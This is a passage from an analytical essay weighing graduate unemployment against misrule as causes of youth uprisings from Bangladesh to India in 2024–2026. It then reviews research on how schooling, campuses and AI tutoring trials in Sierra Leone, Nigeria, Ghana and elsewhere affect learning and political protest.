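Graduates' prospects in Bangladesh remain poor. The latest official survey put unemployment at 13.54 percent among the highly educated of all ages, against 1.25 percent among people with no formal education, and counted about 885,000 jobless university graduates (IANS, *Bangladesh's educated youth face rising unemployment, shrinking career prospects*, 2026). A World Bank study found that 44 percent of the country's graduates work informal jobs (bdnews24, *44% of university graduates in Bangladesh work informal jobs*, 2026).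 In November 2026 the education minister, Ehsanul Hoque Milon, said that education "must not become a factory for producing unemployed graduates" and told universities to favour subjects that lead to work (Bangla Mirror, *Education must address job market demands*, 2026).

### Kenya: taxes

The Kenyan protests of June 2024 opposed a Finance Bill that would have raised taxes on everyday goods to help the government pay its debts. Young people organised online, without a party or recognised leaders. On 25 June some of them stormed parliament, and police fired on the crowds. President William Ruto withdrew the bill the next day and soon dismissed almost the whole cabinet. Protests returned in 2025, partly over the death of a blogger in police custody. Chenoweth and Cebul report that dozens of people died in each year and that security forces abducted many young activists. Ruto stayed in office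 through both waves, and the next election is due in August 2027.

Many of the people who led Kenya's 2024 protests online were educated, and a lack of steady work was one of their complaints. But a tax on basic goods hurts a street trader as much as an unemployed graduate. The protesters' demands do not fit the 1977 forecast that jobless school leavers would push Kenya into revolt. Police violence and official extravagance explain more of the anger that followed than unemployment does.

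### Nepal: a social media ban and politicians' children

In early September 2025 the Nepali government blocked 26 social media platforms that had not registered with it. Young Nepalis had been using those platforms to share pictures of "nepo kids", politicians' children who posted their luxuries online. On 8 September students marched in Kathmandu, many in school or college uniform, and police shot 19 people dead. The next day crowds burned the parliament building and politicians' homes, and Prime Minister K.P. Sharma Oli resigned. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *42% of America's recent college grads are working jobs that don't need a degree* that at least 76 people died in all.

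Activists then used the chat service Discord to choose a former chief justice, Sushila Karki, as interim prime minister. Balendra Shah, a rapper who had become mayor of Kathmandu, took over as prime minister after the March 2026 election.

Youth unemployment was about 21 percent, but a national survey had found almost the same rate in 2017/18, so unemployment alone does not explain the 2025 uprising. The ban explains the timing, and the shootings explain why a student march became a revolt. The "nepo kids" posts are harder to attribute to either bad government or schooling, because people used them to complain about corruption but also to compare those who get a good life through family connections with those who have studied and still cannot get one. That kind of relative deprivation does not require a surplus of graduates, though it would probably be stronger where there is one.

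### Madagascar and Morocco: public services

Protests over failing public services began in both countries in the last week of September 2025. In Madagascar, power and water cuts could last more than twelve hours. President Andry Rajoelina dismissed the government, but the protests went on. The UN counted at least 22 deaths, according to Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace. After an elite army unit sided with the protesters in October, Rajoelina fled. Colonel Michael Randrianirina, one of the unit's officers, became president and promised elections within two years.

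A surplus of graduates is very unlikely to have caused the protests in Madagascar, where only about one young person in twenty goes on to higher education. Students did help start the protests, which fits the idea that schooling makes people better at organising, but almost everybody in the capital shared their complaint.

In Morocco, the deaths of eight women after caesareans at a public hospital in Agadir angered people who saw the government spending heavily on stadiums for the 2030 World Cup. An anonymous online group called GenZ 212, after the country's telephone code, demanded better hospitals and schools, as well as jobs for young people. Some protests turned violent. Three people died, police arrested more than 2,400, and prosecutors charged more than 1,500. The protests were over by mid-October. The government promised about 140 billion dirhams ($15 billion) for health and education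 in 2026 and about 27,000 new posts in those services.

Chenoweth and Cebul stress that the Moroccan protesters wanted state investment in services, not an end to the monarchy. Unemployment was about 35 percent among young people but about 19 percent among graduates of all ages. The protesters' complaints resemble the broken social contract that some economists blame for the 2011 uprisings. But services and graduate jobs can be closely linked, as with the 27,000 posts, because a government that hires more nurses and teachers is also hiring graduates.

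### India: exam leaks

More than two million young Indians sat the national entrance exam for medical colleges on 3 May 2026, competing for a far smaller number of places. Investigators found that questions had leaked, and the government cancelled the results and ordered everybody to sit the exam again. On 15 May the chief justice, Surya Kant, compared unemployed young people who turn to activism to cockroaches, and later said that the remark was about people with fake degrees. Abhijeet Dipke, a 30-year-old Indian graduate of Boston University, responded by founding the Cockroach Janta Party, a parody of Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party. (*Janta* means "people".)

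The Cockroach Janta Party gained millions of followers online. At its first demonstration in Delhi, on 6 June, hundreds of people, mostly students and recent graduates, wore cockroach masks and carried worn exam books, according to Global Voices' *The meme that became a movement* (2026). They wanted the education minister, Dharmendra Pradhan, to resign. On 20 July police used pellet guns, tear gas and batons against a march in the capital, according to Global Issues' *The Cockroach Janta Party Brings Together Everyone Who Has Been Neglected* (2026). Protests then spread to all 28 states. ACLED, an organisation that records political violence and protest around the world, counted more than 400 protests in a single week, nearly all of them peaceful, in *How did the 'Cockroach Janta Party' take on Modi — and win?* (2026).

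Pradhan resigned on 25 July. Kumar (2026) notes in *Pradhan resigns as education minister* that the only other minister to quit under public pressure since Modi took office in 2014 was M.J. Akbar, a junior minister accused of sexual harassment in 2018. The movement called off its protests. IntelliNews' *Cockroach Party protests in India end with government accepting all demands* (2026) describes a complete victory, but Sen (2026) wrote in *The Cockroach Protests* on the same day that some issues were still pending. On 31 July the government introduced a bill with longer prison terms for leaking exam papers.

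In the autumn the movement turned to alleged errors in the electoral rolls. On 10 October it tried to hold a banned demonstration in Delhi with opposition parties and other groups, and police detained thousands of people. The movement paused its protests a few days later for the festival season, then backed an opposition rally on 1 November (IANS, *Cockroach Janta Party extends support to INDIA Bloc's November 1 rally*, 2026). By 19 November the Indian site Gulte had published an article headed *What Happened To Cockroach Movement Suddenly?* Modi remains prime minister, and the next general election is due in 2029.

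Priya and Abraham see the protests as a sign that graduates and their parents no longer trust that a degree leads to a good job. That may be why people with no interest in medical school joined in. But the people the leaks harmed were school leavers trying to enter university, and a resit for two million candidates gives many families a grievance in any job market.

The same exam helps to separate the two explanations. In 2024 it also had a scandal over leaked questions, with protests, but Pradhan, who was already the minister, kept his job. The labour market for graduates was much the same in both years. In 2026, however, the government cancelled the exam nationwide, the chief justice insulted the unemployed, and police fired pellets at students. Those differences favour misrule as the explanation for the timing, although one pair of events cannot settle the matter.

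### France: schools and university places

Lichtenberg's article, which is built around Turchin's idea of elite overproduction, presents the French school protests of autumn 2026 alongside those in Nepal and India. French pupils began walking out in mid-September over teacher shortages, classes that sometimes exceed 40 pupils, and Parcoursup, the national platform that allocates places in higher education. The walkouts were continuing in late October.

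The parallel is weak because the French pupils have not yet entered the labour market, and in France, as in most rich countries, people with degrees are less likely to be unemployed than people without them. Like India's medical candidates, the pupils are competing for places that lead to better careers, in their case through Parcoursup, but they mostly want ordinary school funding.

### How the cases compare

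| Uprising or protest | Fits the graduate account? | Fits the misrule account? |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, 2024 | Yes: a contest for scarce government posts | Yes: unfair quotas, then killings |
| Kenya, 2024–25 | Weakly: joblessness in the background | Yes: taxes and police violence |
| Nepal, 2025 | Partly: poor prospects sharpened resentment | Yes: censorship, corruption and shootings |
| Madagascar, 2025 | No: very few graduates | Yes: power and water cuts |
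| Morocco, 2025 | Weakly: jobs were one demand among many | Yes: poor hospitals and schools |
| India, 2026 | Partly: anger at the value of degrees | Yes: leaked exams and a violent police response |
| France, 2026 | No: pupils, in a country where degrees pay | Partly: underfunded schools |

None of the seven cases fits only the graduate account, and only Bangladesh and India fit both accounts well enough for graduate jobs to be a serious part of the explanation. They are also the only two cases where the government controlled what people were competing for.

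The misrule column makes bad government look like a stronger explanation than it is. "Misrule" covers taxes, censorship, blackouts, crowded classrooms and police shootings, and few people who join an uprising think their government is doing a good job. The explanation therefore fits every protest after the event, so it explains little. To compete with the graduate unemployment explanation, it would have to identify in advance which badly governed countries were at risk.

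Supporters of this argument object that a steady joblessness rate of 35 to 40 percent cannot explain an uprising in India. The same objection applies to corruption, which is also common and changes slowly. Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, scores countries from 0 (highly corrupt) to 100 (very clean), using the views of experts and business people. Between 2012 and 2024 Kenya's score rose from 27 to 32 and Nepal's from 27 to 34. Both countries were still badly corrupt, but on this measure they had improved before their uprisings. Bangladesh's score fell only slightly, from 26 to 23.

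In most of these countries, the sudden change was something the government did, such as banning a website, proposing a tax or shooting students. Such acts best explain the timing of the uprisings, but they also often happen without consequences. In Tanzania, security forces killed more than a thousand people in a crackdown on youth protests after the late 2025 election, according to Chenoweth and Cebul, and the government survived. Repression enlarged the protests in Bangladesh, Nepal and India but ended them in Morocco.

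Chenoweth and Cebul support their emphasis on corruption with the protesters' own complaints. Besides Nepal's "nepo kids", they cite a housing allowance for Indonesian members of parliament many times larger than the minimum wage, and more than 2 billion dollars missing from flood defences in the Philippines. These examples are convincing evidence of what people protested about, but less reliable evidence of why they were available and willing to protest. A doctor, a street trader and an unemployed graduate can all complain about corruption, so organisers have good reason to put it first. A graduate who blames a bribe for losing a post is complaining about both corruption and jobs. After the 2011 uprisings, majorities of Egyptian and Tunisian protesters named each of these complaints.

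The accounts of the newer uprisings are not based on surveys like the Arab Barometer, which made it possible to estimate the share of jobless graduates among protesters in Tunisia. Vision of Humanity describes many of the participants as graduates or students with few job opportunities, but gives no figures, so nobody can make the same estimate for these uprisings.

Chenoweth and Cebul's statistics measure young people's participation in uprisings and how often those uprisings succeed, not what causes them. The figures come from a study of 209 nonviolent campaigns between 1990 and 2020 that aimed to remove a national leader or win independence. Young people made up at least a quarter of those on the front line in 80 percent of the campaigns. Where they made up more than half, the average campaign was over twice as likely to succeed as one in which they made up less than a tenth. Part of that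 gap may arise because young people join campaigns that already look likely to win. Another study Chenoweth and Cebul cite found no link between young people's participation and lower youth unemployment in the following years, which is consistent with Bangladesh since 2024 and Tunisia since 2011.

### Countries with jobless graduates and no uprising

All of these statistics come from campaigns that took place, and the table above includes only countries where people protested. Neither can establish what causes uprisings, because both leave out the countries where nothing happened, a problem statisticians call selecting on the outcome.

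Looking only at countries that had uprisings can mislead. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 out of 100 countries have an uprising, and 7 of those 10 have many jobless graduates. If 40 of the 100 countries have many jobless graduates, then 7 of those 40 have an uprising, or 17.5 percent, compared with 3 of the other 60, or 5 percent. But if 70 of the 100 countries have many jobless graduates, the risk is 7 in 70 for them and 3 in 30 for the rest. Both are 10 percent, so graduate unemployment makes no difference. Someone who looks only at the ten uprisings sees the same 7 out of 10 in both cases.

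Jordan in 2011, China in 2023, Thailand in 2025 and Egypt throughout Sisi's rule all had many educated young people out of work, but none of them had a revolution. In June 2026, about 42 percent of recent graduates in the United States were in jobs that do not normally need a degree, slightly below the share in October 2020, according to Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures reported by Lichtenberg.

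Morocco is the most telling example, because few countries have had such well-organised unemployed graduates for so long. They formed a national association in 1991 and have demonstrated for decades outside parliament in Rabat to demand government posts. They won some posts but did not bring down a government. In 2025, deaths in a hospital triggered the country's largest youth protests in years.

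The misrule account should be tested the same way. Equatorial Guinea and Turkmenistan have been among the most corrupt and repressive states in the world for decades, and neither has had an uprising on the scale of Nepal's. Severe repression may prevent protest altogether. If so, the risk of an uprising would be greatest where the government is bad enough to anger people but too weak to scare them out of protesting.

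Elections matter too. Ruto and Modi, who can be voted out, both made concessions and stayed in power, which fits Campante and Chor's idea that elections give discontent an outlet. Hasina, who had won three disputed elections in a row, was forced from power. Nepal is the exception, because Oli fell less than three years after a competitive election.

For a better test, researchers would have to measure graduate unemployment, corruption and repression in every country before the uprisings began, then check which were associated with revolt. Many governments do not publish comparable graduate unemployment rates, and seven cases are too few to separate causes that tend to occur together. Campante and Chor's regressions on changes of leader have other faults, but they did include countries where the leader did not change.

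## How disappointed graduates come to protest

Studies of individuals can help separate the effects of schooling from those of bad government. People in the same country live under the same officials and police, so if the more educated among them think or act differently, bad government cannot be the whole reason.

Education could lead someone towards protest in three ways. It can raise expectations that the job market then disappoints, give people the knowledge and skills to act politically, and bring them together on a campus, where they discover that others share their complaints and can organise with them. Only the first requires a shortage of graduate jobs. If protest comes mainly from political skills or from campuses, a country could create plenty of jobs for its graduates and still see them protest.

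### Expectations that the job market disappoints

The best evidence on disappointment comes from Chile, where enrolment in higher education has grown greatly since 1990. For *Great expectations* (2024), the political scientist Loreto Cox worked with 49 institutions that together enrolled 72 percent of the country's undergraduates. Cox surveyed 14,233 students and recent graduates around the time they finished in 2016, and 3,948 of them again a year later.

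Most had overestimated what they would earn. On average, they expected to earn 24 percent more than earlier graduates of the same course earned four years after finishing, according to MIT GOV/LAB, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that helped fund the work. One in ten overestimated by about 85 percent or more. A year after graduation, 65 percent were earning less than they had expected.

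In an experiment within the first survey, all the students stated the salary they expected, and Cox then told a random half of them what past graduates of their course had earned before asking everyone about politics. Suppose two students both expected 1,000 dollars a month, but graduates of their course earned 700, and only one of the students was told. If their political opinions then differed, the bad news could be the reason. It takes thousands of students, rather than one pair, to reveal a pattern.

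The larger the gap between what students expected and what they learned, the more they moved towards the view that government, not just individuals, should be responsible for people's welfare. Graduates whose own pay fell short moved the same way over the following year. Pleasant surprises had weaker effects than unpleasant ones. Cox suggests that disappointed graduates became less convinced that people can rise in society, and so wanted the state to do more.

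The experiment rules out other differences between people as an explanation, but it measured opinions in the same sitting as the news. The follow-up covered a year of real experience, but only 28 percent of the original group answered it, and graduates who earn less than they expected may differ from the rest in other ways.

Cox measured opinions, not protest, and someone can come to favour a bigger welfare state without ever attending a march. Cox suggests that the results may help explain protests by young, educated people, but did not test that. The graduates' views of their government suggest that they might express their disappointment in elections instead. In a doctoral thesis, *Essays on politics and education* (2019), Cox reported that disappointed graduates turned against the left-wing government then in office, even though their own views had moved to the left. That fits Campante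 and Chor's finding that the combination of schooling and unemployment is associated with more changes of leader, most of them peaceful.

Disappointment is also too common to explain protest by itself. In 2017, a fairly quiet year, two-thirds of Chile's new graduates were earning less than they had expected. The country's largest protests in decades came in October 2019, after the Santiago metro raised its fares by 30 pesos. Secondary school pupils, not graduates, started them by jumping the turnstiles. The students who held mass protests in 2011 to demand cheaper and better education had not graduated either.

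Governments can also disappoint people by withholding education. After the 1973 coup, Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship steadily cut the number of college places in Chile. According to *Dictatorship, Higher Education and Social Mobility*, counties where enrolment fell furthest voted more heavily against Pinochet in the 1988 plebiscite that led to the return of democracy. Those counties may also have suffered in other ways, so the cuts may not explain the whole difference.

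### What learning does to political attitudes

A scholarship competition in western Kenya provides stronger evidence on political knowledge and attitudes, because the participating schools were chosen at random. In 2001 a Dutch charity offered awards to sixth-grade girls in 34 primary schools in Busia, a poor rural district, with another 35 schools as a comparison group. Girls who scored in the top 15 percent on their exams won grants worth about 38 dollars over two years, when the average income in Kenya was about 400 dollars a year.

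In *Education as Liberation?* (2016), Friedman, Kremer and colleagues traced the girls four to five years later, when they were 17 to 21, and analysed answers from 1,387 of them. Those from the programme schools still scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher on tests. Girls with little chance of winning a prize had also improved, probably because teachers and pupils in those schools attended more regularly and worked harder. The main political results also held among these girls, so learning probably mattered more than a prize's money or prestige.

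| | Comparison schools | Programme schools | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had attended some secondary school | 30% | 39% | Yes |
| Named the *Daily Nation*, a serious national paper, as their favourite news source | 31% | 41% | Yes |
| Were interested in public affairs | 26% | 23% | No |
| Agreed that violence is sometimes necessary for a just cause in politics | 23% | 29% | On one of two measures |

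The young women from programme schools could also name more national politicians. They were less willing to defer to authority and less satisfied with the government, the economy and Kenyan democracy, although the economy was growing by about 6 percent a year. They were less likely to accept that men may beat their wives and children. But schooling had not made them more likely to plan to vote, join community groups or believe they could influence politics.

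The result on political violence is the most alarming and the least certain. The share of people who accepted such violence rose by about six percentage points, which was barely statistically significant. The increase was no longer significant when Friedman and colleagues also accounted for how strongly people held their views. They tested dozens of outcomes, so a few would probably appear significant by chance. They call the evidence "suggestive" in the published article, but in the summary of a 2011 working paper they had stated without that qualification that acceptance of political violence increased.

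Accepting violence in a survey is also very different from taking part in it. The interviews ended in February 2007, ten months before a disputed presidential election set off ethnic killings across Kenya, so they cannot show who joined in. They covered only women, but young men do most of the fighting in political violence.

More than half of the young women were still in school, and few could have been looking for graduate jobs, so their dissatisfaction came before any disappointment in the job market. This is evidence against the idea that schooling makes people discontented only when they don't benefit financially from it. It doesn't show whether discontented people are more likely to protest once they are unemployed.

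The trial also gives a reason to distrust surveys that compare educated people with less educated ones. Kenyan schools are strict, and pupils who will not accept authority tend to leave early or do badly. Those who stay are therefore more deferential to begin with, which hides some of the effect of schooling. Among girls in the comparison schools, those who scored 1 SD higher on tests were only 0.18 SD less satisfied with the authorities. Based on the randomized programme, the estimated fall in satisfaction for the same difference in scores is 1.15 SD. That estimate is very imprecise, with a plausible range of roughly 0.2 to 2.1, and it assumes that the programme affected attitudes only through what the girls learned. Even so, surveys that find educated people only slightly more critical of their governments may understate how far schooling made them so.

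### When educated people withdraw

In Zimbabwe, more schooling led to less political activity. A major reform at independence in 1980 widened access to education, and people young enough to benefit got more schooling than people only slightly older. Researchers compared the two groups as adults. The World Bank's *Deliberate Disengagement* (2016) reports that the more educated were substantially less likely to vote, contact politicians or attend community meetings. They were also better off, more interested in politics, more supportive of democracy and more critical of the government.

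The researchers call this deliberate disengagement. Educated people understood that the ruling party would not let itself lose and saw no point in lending its elections legitimacy. The best support for this reading is that the negative effect of schooling on participation disappeared after the 2008 election, which was more competitive and led to a temporary power-sharing government. Duarte, who summarised the work for the Harvard Kennedy School, notes that the researchers also tested and rejected other explanations, such as greater repression of educated people.

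Voting takes little time, so the opportunity cost of protest cannot explain why educated Zimbabweans stopped voting. They seem to have thought voting was useless. Chile's disappointed graduates could vote a government out, and they turned against the one in office.

The Zimbabwe study covered only activities that the regime permitted, so it does not show that schooling keeps people from protesting. Someone who has given up on elections might stay at home or join a demonstration. African Arguments' *Youths in Zimbabwe Are Not Rejecting Politics* describes young people there who avoid formal party membership but take part in politics through informal, short-lived ties. If that is right, surveys of voting and meeting attendance miss part of their political activity.

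### What a campus adds

A critical, well-informed person cannot stage a protest alone. Universities bring together thousands of people of about the same age who have flexible timetables and see one another every day. If Kuran is right that people hide their dislike of a government until they learn how many others share it, a campus is a good place for students to learn how many others do.

*Chaos on Campus* (Dahlum and Wig, 2020) tested whether universities produce protest, using the locations of universities and protests in 62 countries in Africa and Central America from 1991 to 2016. It divided the countries into squares on a map and, much as Rohner and Saia had done with Indonesian districts, compared changes in protest between squares that gained universities and squares that did not. Protest increased where the number of universities grew.

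One objection is that governments open universities in places that are already growing and becoming more restless. Dahlum and Wig looked for signs that these places were already developing differently from others and found none. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, since no statistical test can detect every local change that coincided with a university's opening.

They also found that protests linked to universities were more likely in dictatorships, and that protests in places with universities were more likely to concern democracy and human rights. Neither finding suggests that a lack of graduate jobs in particular causes protest. Many people on a campus are students who have not yet looked for graduate work, so universities could produce protest even in a country that employs all its graduates. Graduate unemployment could instead help explain why some students keep protesting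 after they leave university. A student protester who graduates and finds a good job has a reason to stop, while one who finds none may carry on, with the friends and experience gained at university.

Campus organising is sometimes violent. In *Learning for Life, or Learning to Fight?* (2026), Anders Themnér and colleagues at Uppsala University examined organised student violence at public universities in West Africa from 2000 to 2022. They note that student activism has often driven democratic change in Africa, but describe many universities as highly militarised, with students using violence to express collective grievances.

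Earlier work by the same two researchers suggests that education also matters outside universities. Dahlum and Wig (2018), in *Educating Demonstrators*, matched more than 600,000 survey respondents in Africa to records of protests, and found more protest in areas where people were better educated. To argue that schooling was the cause, they used the locations of colonial-era Christian missions, which ran many of the continent's early schools. The argument holds only if the missions affect protest today through schooling alone, but they may also have left behind churches and associations that help people organise. Dahlum and Wig also tested whether people in better-educated areas protested because they had more opportunity or more grievances, and found mixed evidence for both.

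### What an AI tutor would add

None of this research is about AI tutors, so what it means for them is a matter of inference.

AI tutoring would probably raise pupils' job expectations only where it leads to a qualification they can show an employer. Chile's graduates were disappointed with the return on a degree. A pupil who understands fractions better but leaves school with the same certificate has less reason than a graduate to expect an office job, unless the tutor helps that pupil win a place at university.

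Knowledge and skills are the most likely route to protest. The Kenyan programme raised girls' test scores modestly, and several years later they knew more about politics and thought less of their government. Some of that probably came from attending secondary school, which a tutor would not necessarily lead them to do. But the girls also switched from radio to newspapers, partly because their English had improved, so a tutor that teaches reading might have more political effect than one that teaches only maths.

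People also ask general chatbots about politics. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) found political content in 3.9 percent of 4.3 million conversations from 2023 to 2025. Among conversations with a recorded location, the share was highest in sub-Saharan Africa, at 5.8 percent, against 2.3 percent in North America. Almost two-thirds of the political messages were requests for information or an explanation, and another 13 percent were requests for help with writing. If chatbots can explain a law or draft a petition for someone who left school at twelve, graduates may lose some of the advantage that makes them useful to a protest movement.

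An AI tutor does not bring people together. Conversations with a chatbot are normally private, so a discontented student cannot learn from them how many others feel the same. Pupils who use a tutor in a school lab already meet at school, so the tutor adds no new meeting place. In Zu's data, just over 1 percent of political messages were about mobilising people, organising for a party, or getting legal and official help. This figure may be too low, because the users had agreed to make their conversations public, and people planning a banned demonstration would avoid such a service. The users were also not a representative sample.

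For political reasons, Myanmar's military rulers tried to provide education without a campus. They shut the universities after student protests in December 1996 and were still reopening them in January 2000, when critics accused them of moving departments out of the capital to prevent unrest, according to Times Higher Education's *Burma lets students trickle back* (2000). The authorities ordered ten universities built on the edges of Yangon between 1988 and 2010 and promoted distance learning, in which students took books home and came in only for exams. By 2016 about two-thirds of the country's 600,000 students were distance learners, according to Frontier Myanmar's *The daunting task of reforming Myanmar's ruined universities*.

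In 2007, Buddhist monks rather than students led the largest protests of those years. The monks still lived together in monasteries, which fits the idea that gathering matters, although one case cannot establish it. The policy did not keep students quiet for good. In 2014 and 2015, after a partial political opening, they marched across the country against a new education law until police broke up the protest by force. After the coup of February 2021, many protested by refusing the new junta's order to return to their campuses, as Radio Free Asia reported in *Students Ignore Myanmar Junta's Order to Return to Campus Amid Turmoil*.

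The policy also ruined the teaching. An AI tutor could prevent much of that damage, because students could learn reasonably well without ever meeting. A government afraid of its students might then be tempted to offer tutors instead of university buildings.

A new campus might not add much to protest, because social media may already serve some of the same purposes. Protesters in Kenya, Nepal and Morocco organised largely online, and angry posts can reveal shared discontent faster than conversations in a lecture hall. Online contacts may be weaker than friendships from a shared dormitory, which could make such movements start and fade faster. If social media is a good enough substitute for a campus, AI tutors could add to unrest even where no new universities open. Otherwise, the risk depends more on how many university places governments create for the pupils whom tutors help to qualify.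 Dahlum and Wig's data end in 2016, before most people in poorer countries had a smartphone. Extending them would show whether a new university still increases protest as much in places where nearly every young person is now online.

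## How many more qualified people AI tutoring could produce

AI tutoring can increase the number of graduates only if pupils learn more from it, keep what they learn, pass exams they would otherwise fail, and find a place in higher education. Researchers in several poorer countries have tested whether pupils learn more, but have rarely checked whether the gains last. The number of places in higher education depends on governments and universities.

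### Trials in Sierra Leone, Nigeria and Ghana

Most of the evidence from poorer countries comes from three randomized trials in West Africa. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes one that the company ran in Sierra Leone with Fab AI, an organisation that promotes technology for the children who learn least. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes a World Bank trial of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot in Nigeria. Henkel (2024) evaluated Rori, a maths tutor that Ghanaian pupils use over WhatsApp.

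| | Sierra Leone | Nigeria | Ghana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 1,763 aged 13 or over, in 48 classes at 12 schools | 1,328 aged about 15, at 9 schools | About 1,000 in grades 3 to 9, at 11 schools |
| Subject | Mathematics | English | Mathematics |
| Time with the tutor | Half of maths lessons for 8 weeks | Twelve 90-minute sessions over 6 weeks | Two 30-minute sessions a week for 8 months |
| Extra teaching time? | No | Yes | Yes |
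| Gain | 0.26 SD | 0.31 SD overall, 0.23 SD in English | 0.37 SD |

Google's trial isolates the tutor's effect most clearly, because the pupils spent no extra time on maths. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose which classes would use Gemini, Google's chatbot, in a mode that mostly asks guiding questions. Pairs of pupils shared a tablet or computer. The teacher chose the topic, wrote the opening prompts and led a discussion at the end. An outside firm set and scored the tests.

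The measured gain was 0.258 SD, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. If tutoring had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large about three times in a hundred (p = 0.029). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, so the true effect could be negligible or very large. The whole gain came from grade 8. In grade 7, classes that used Gemini scored about 0.08 SD below those that did not, a result that Google reports only in an appendix.

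In Nigeria, De Simone and colleagues offered after-school sessions at nine public schools in Benin City that already had computer labs. Just over half of the eligible pupils signed up, and a lottery decided which of them got in. The pupils worked in pairs with Copilot while teachers walked around the room and kept them on task. The 0.31 SD gain was on a test that covered digital skills and knowledge of AI as well as English, which partly explains why it exceeds the gain in English. The most reassuring result is a gain of 0.21 SD on the schools' own English exam, which covered the whole year's work, not just the six weeks of the programme.

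This trial has two weaknesses. The comparison group got no extra lessons, so eighteen more hours of English without a chatbot might also have helped. De Simone and colleagues doubt this, since tutoring in large groups usually achieves little. The second weakness is dropout, as only 64 percent of the pupils who won the lottery and 50 percent of those who lost took the final test. The effect stayed positive when the researchers allowed for this, but it fell to 0.16 SD when they left out the largest school.

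Rising Academies, a company that supports schools in Ghana and three other African countries, developed Rori and helped to evaluate it. Its staff often visited schools to check that they were following the plan. To learn whether Rori works with less supervision, researchers from the company and the University of Ghana planned a 2025 pilot with about 2,500 pupils in 17 schools, including government schools (AEA RCT Registry, *AI, implementation and academic outcomes in poor resource settings*, 2024). J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* describes a full trial due to follow, with about 8,100 pupils in 45 schools. The full trial's results will matter more than those of the first trial, because most Ghanaian children attend government schools.

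### Who gains, and for how long

In both Sierra Leone and Nigeria, pupils who were already doing well gained the most. Google estimates that the effect rose by 0.195 SD for each standard deviation of initial maths skill. On that estimate, a pupil half a standard deviation above average gained about 0.35 SD, and one about 1.3 SD below average gained nothing. In Nigeria, pupils from better-off homes also gained more, perhaps because many poorer pupils had hardly used a computer before.

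A tutor that helps strong pupils most will produce more qualified candidates than its average effect suggests, because they are the ones with a chance of reaching university. It will do less for children who cannot yet read or add.

Google and the World Bank team tested pupils only at the end of their programmes, so nobody knows how much of their gains the pupils kept. De Simone and colleagues calculate that the World Bank programme was worth 0.3 years of high-quality schooling if the gain in English lasted one year, and 0.9 years if it lasted through the three remaining years of secondary school. The girls in Kenya's scholarship programme still scored about 0.2 SD higher four to five years later, so gains can last, but that programme ran for much longer than the six or eight weeks of the tutoring programmes.

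### What current models can do

The chatbot in the Nigerian trial ran on GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Two more recent studies compared AI with human tutors directly.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google and Eedi, 2025) describes how 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools used an online maths platform called Eedi in 2025. When a pupil got a question wrong, the platform offered a written hint or a chat with a tutor, who was either a person or a Google model whose messages a person checked before sending. The checkers sent about three-quarters of the model's 3,617 messages with no more than a character or two changed, and found five factual errors. Pupils who had chatted with the AI got the first question on the next topic right 66.2 percent of the time, compared with 60.7 percent for those who had chatted with a person and 56.2 percent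 for those who had read a hint. The gap between AI and human tutors could be due to chance, as its plausible range runs from −1.4 to 12.4 percentage points. The human checkers also mattered, and their most common correction was to stop the model from asking another probing question when a pupil was losing patience.

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tutoring in which no person checked the AI's messages. The researchers work for the AI arm of Handshake, an American job site for students. They paid 2,383 adults, mostly aged 18 to 23, to answer practice questions for the GRE, an entrance exam for postgraduate courses. Each participant then spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with an expert human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos, and took a second test. The AI tutors raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than the videos did, or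 up to two extra correct answers out of 27. On average they did as well as the human tutors, although the researchers could not establish this for the verbal section alone. The cheapest model that matched the human tutors cost 7 cents a session, compared with 75 dollars for a human tutor.

The researchers had no group that practised GRE questions alone, which might have worked nearly as well, and they tested people only straight after the hour. Even so, the quality of the tutor is probably not what holds AI tutoring back. The remaining problems are mostly about getting pupils to use a tutor regularly and well, which is harder with two 14-year-olds sharing a tablet than with a paid adult who has a good internet connection.

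### When AI help leaves pupils worse off

Pupils can also use a chatbot to avoid the work that would teach them something. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in Turkey in which high school pupils practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that gave hints but held back the answer, or without AI. Compared with pupils who had no AI, those with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems but scored 17 percent worse on a later test taken without it, according to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*. Pupils with the hint version solved 127 percent more practice problems but did no better on the test than those who had practised without AI.

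The hint version removed most of the harm but added no learning, which makes the West African gains seem less certain to repeat elsewhere. One possible reason for the difference is that pupils in Sierra Leone and Nigeria worked in pairs, under a teacher's supervision, on lessons that followed the curriculum. Another is that ordinary teaching there was weaker, so a tutor could add more.

How people use a chatbot seems to matter more than whether they have one. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had American undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, some of them with AI. Those who used AI scored higher on a test taken without it, by 0.27 SD according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted for students who had asked the AI to explain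 things and faded for those who had asked it to write for them. The students chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more diligent. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also cites a trial with 120 participants in which those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

The largest study of unsupervised use, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), followed 26,811 secondary pupils in one Chinese county for 30 months. After pupils started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18 percent and they finished homework in 30 percent less time, but their monthly exam scores fell by 20 percent within six months. Their scores fell by 18 percent on high school entrance exams and 24 percent on university entrance exams, and the full loss appeared only after about two years.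 This was not a randomized trial. Pupils chose when to start, and some may have turned to AI because they were already losing interest in school. Still, the delay suggests that eight-week trials could miss losses of this kind.

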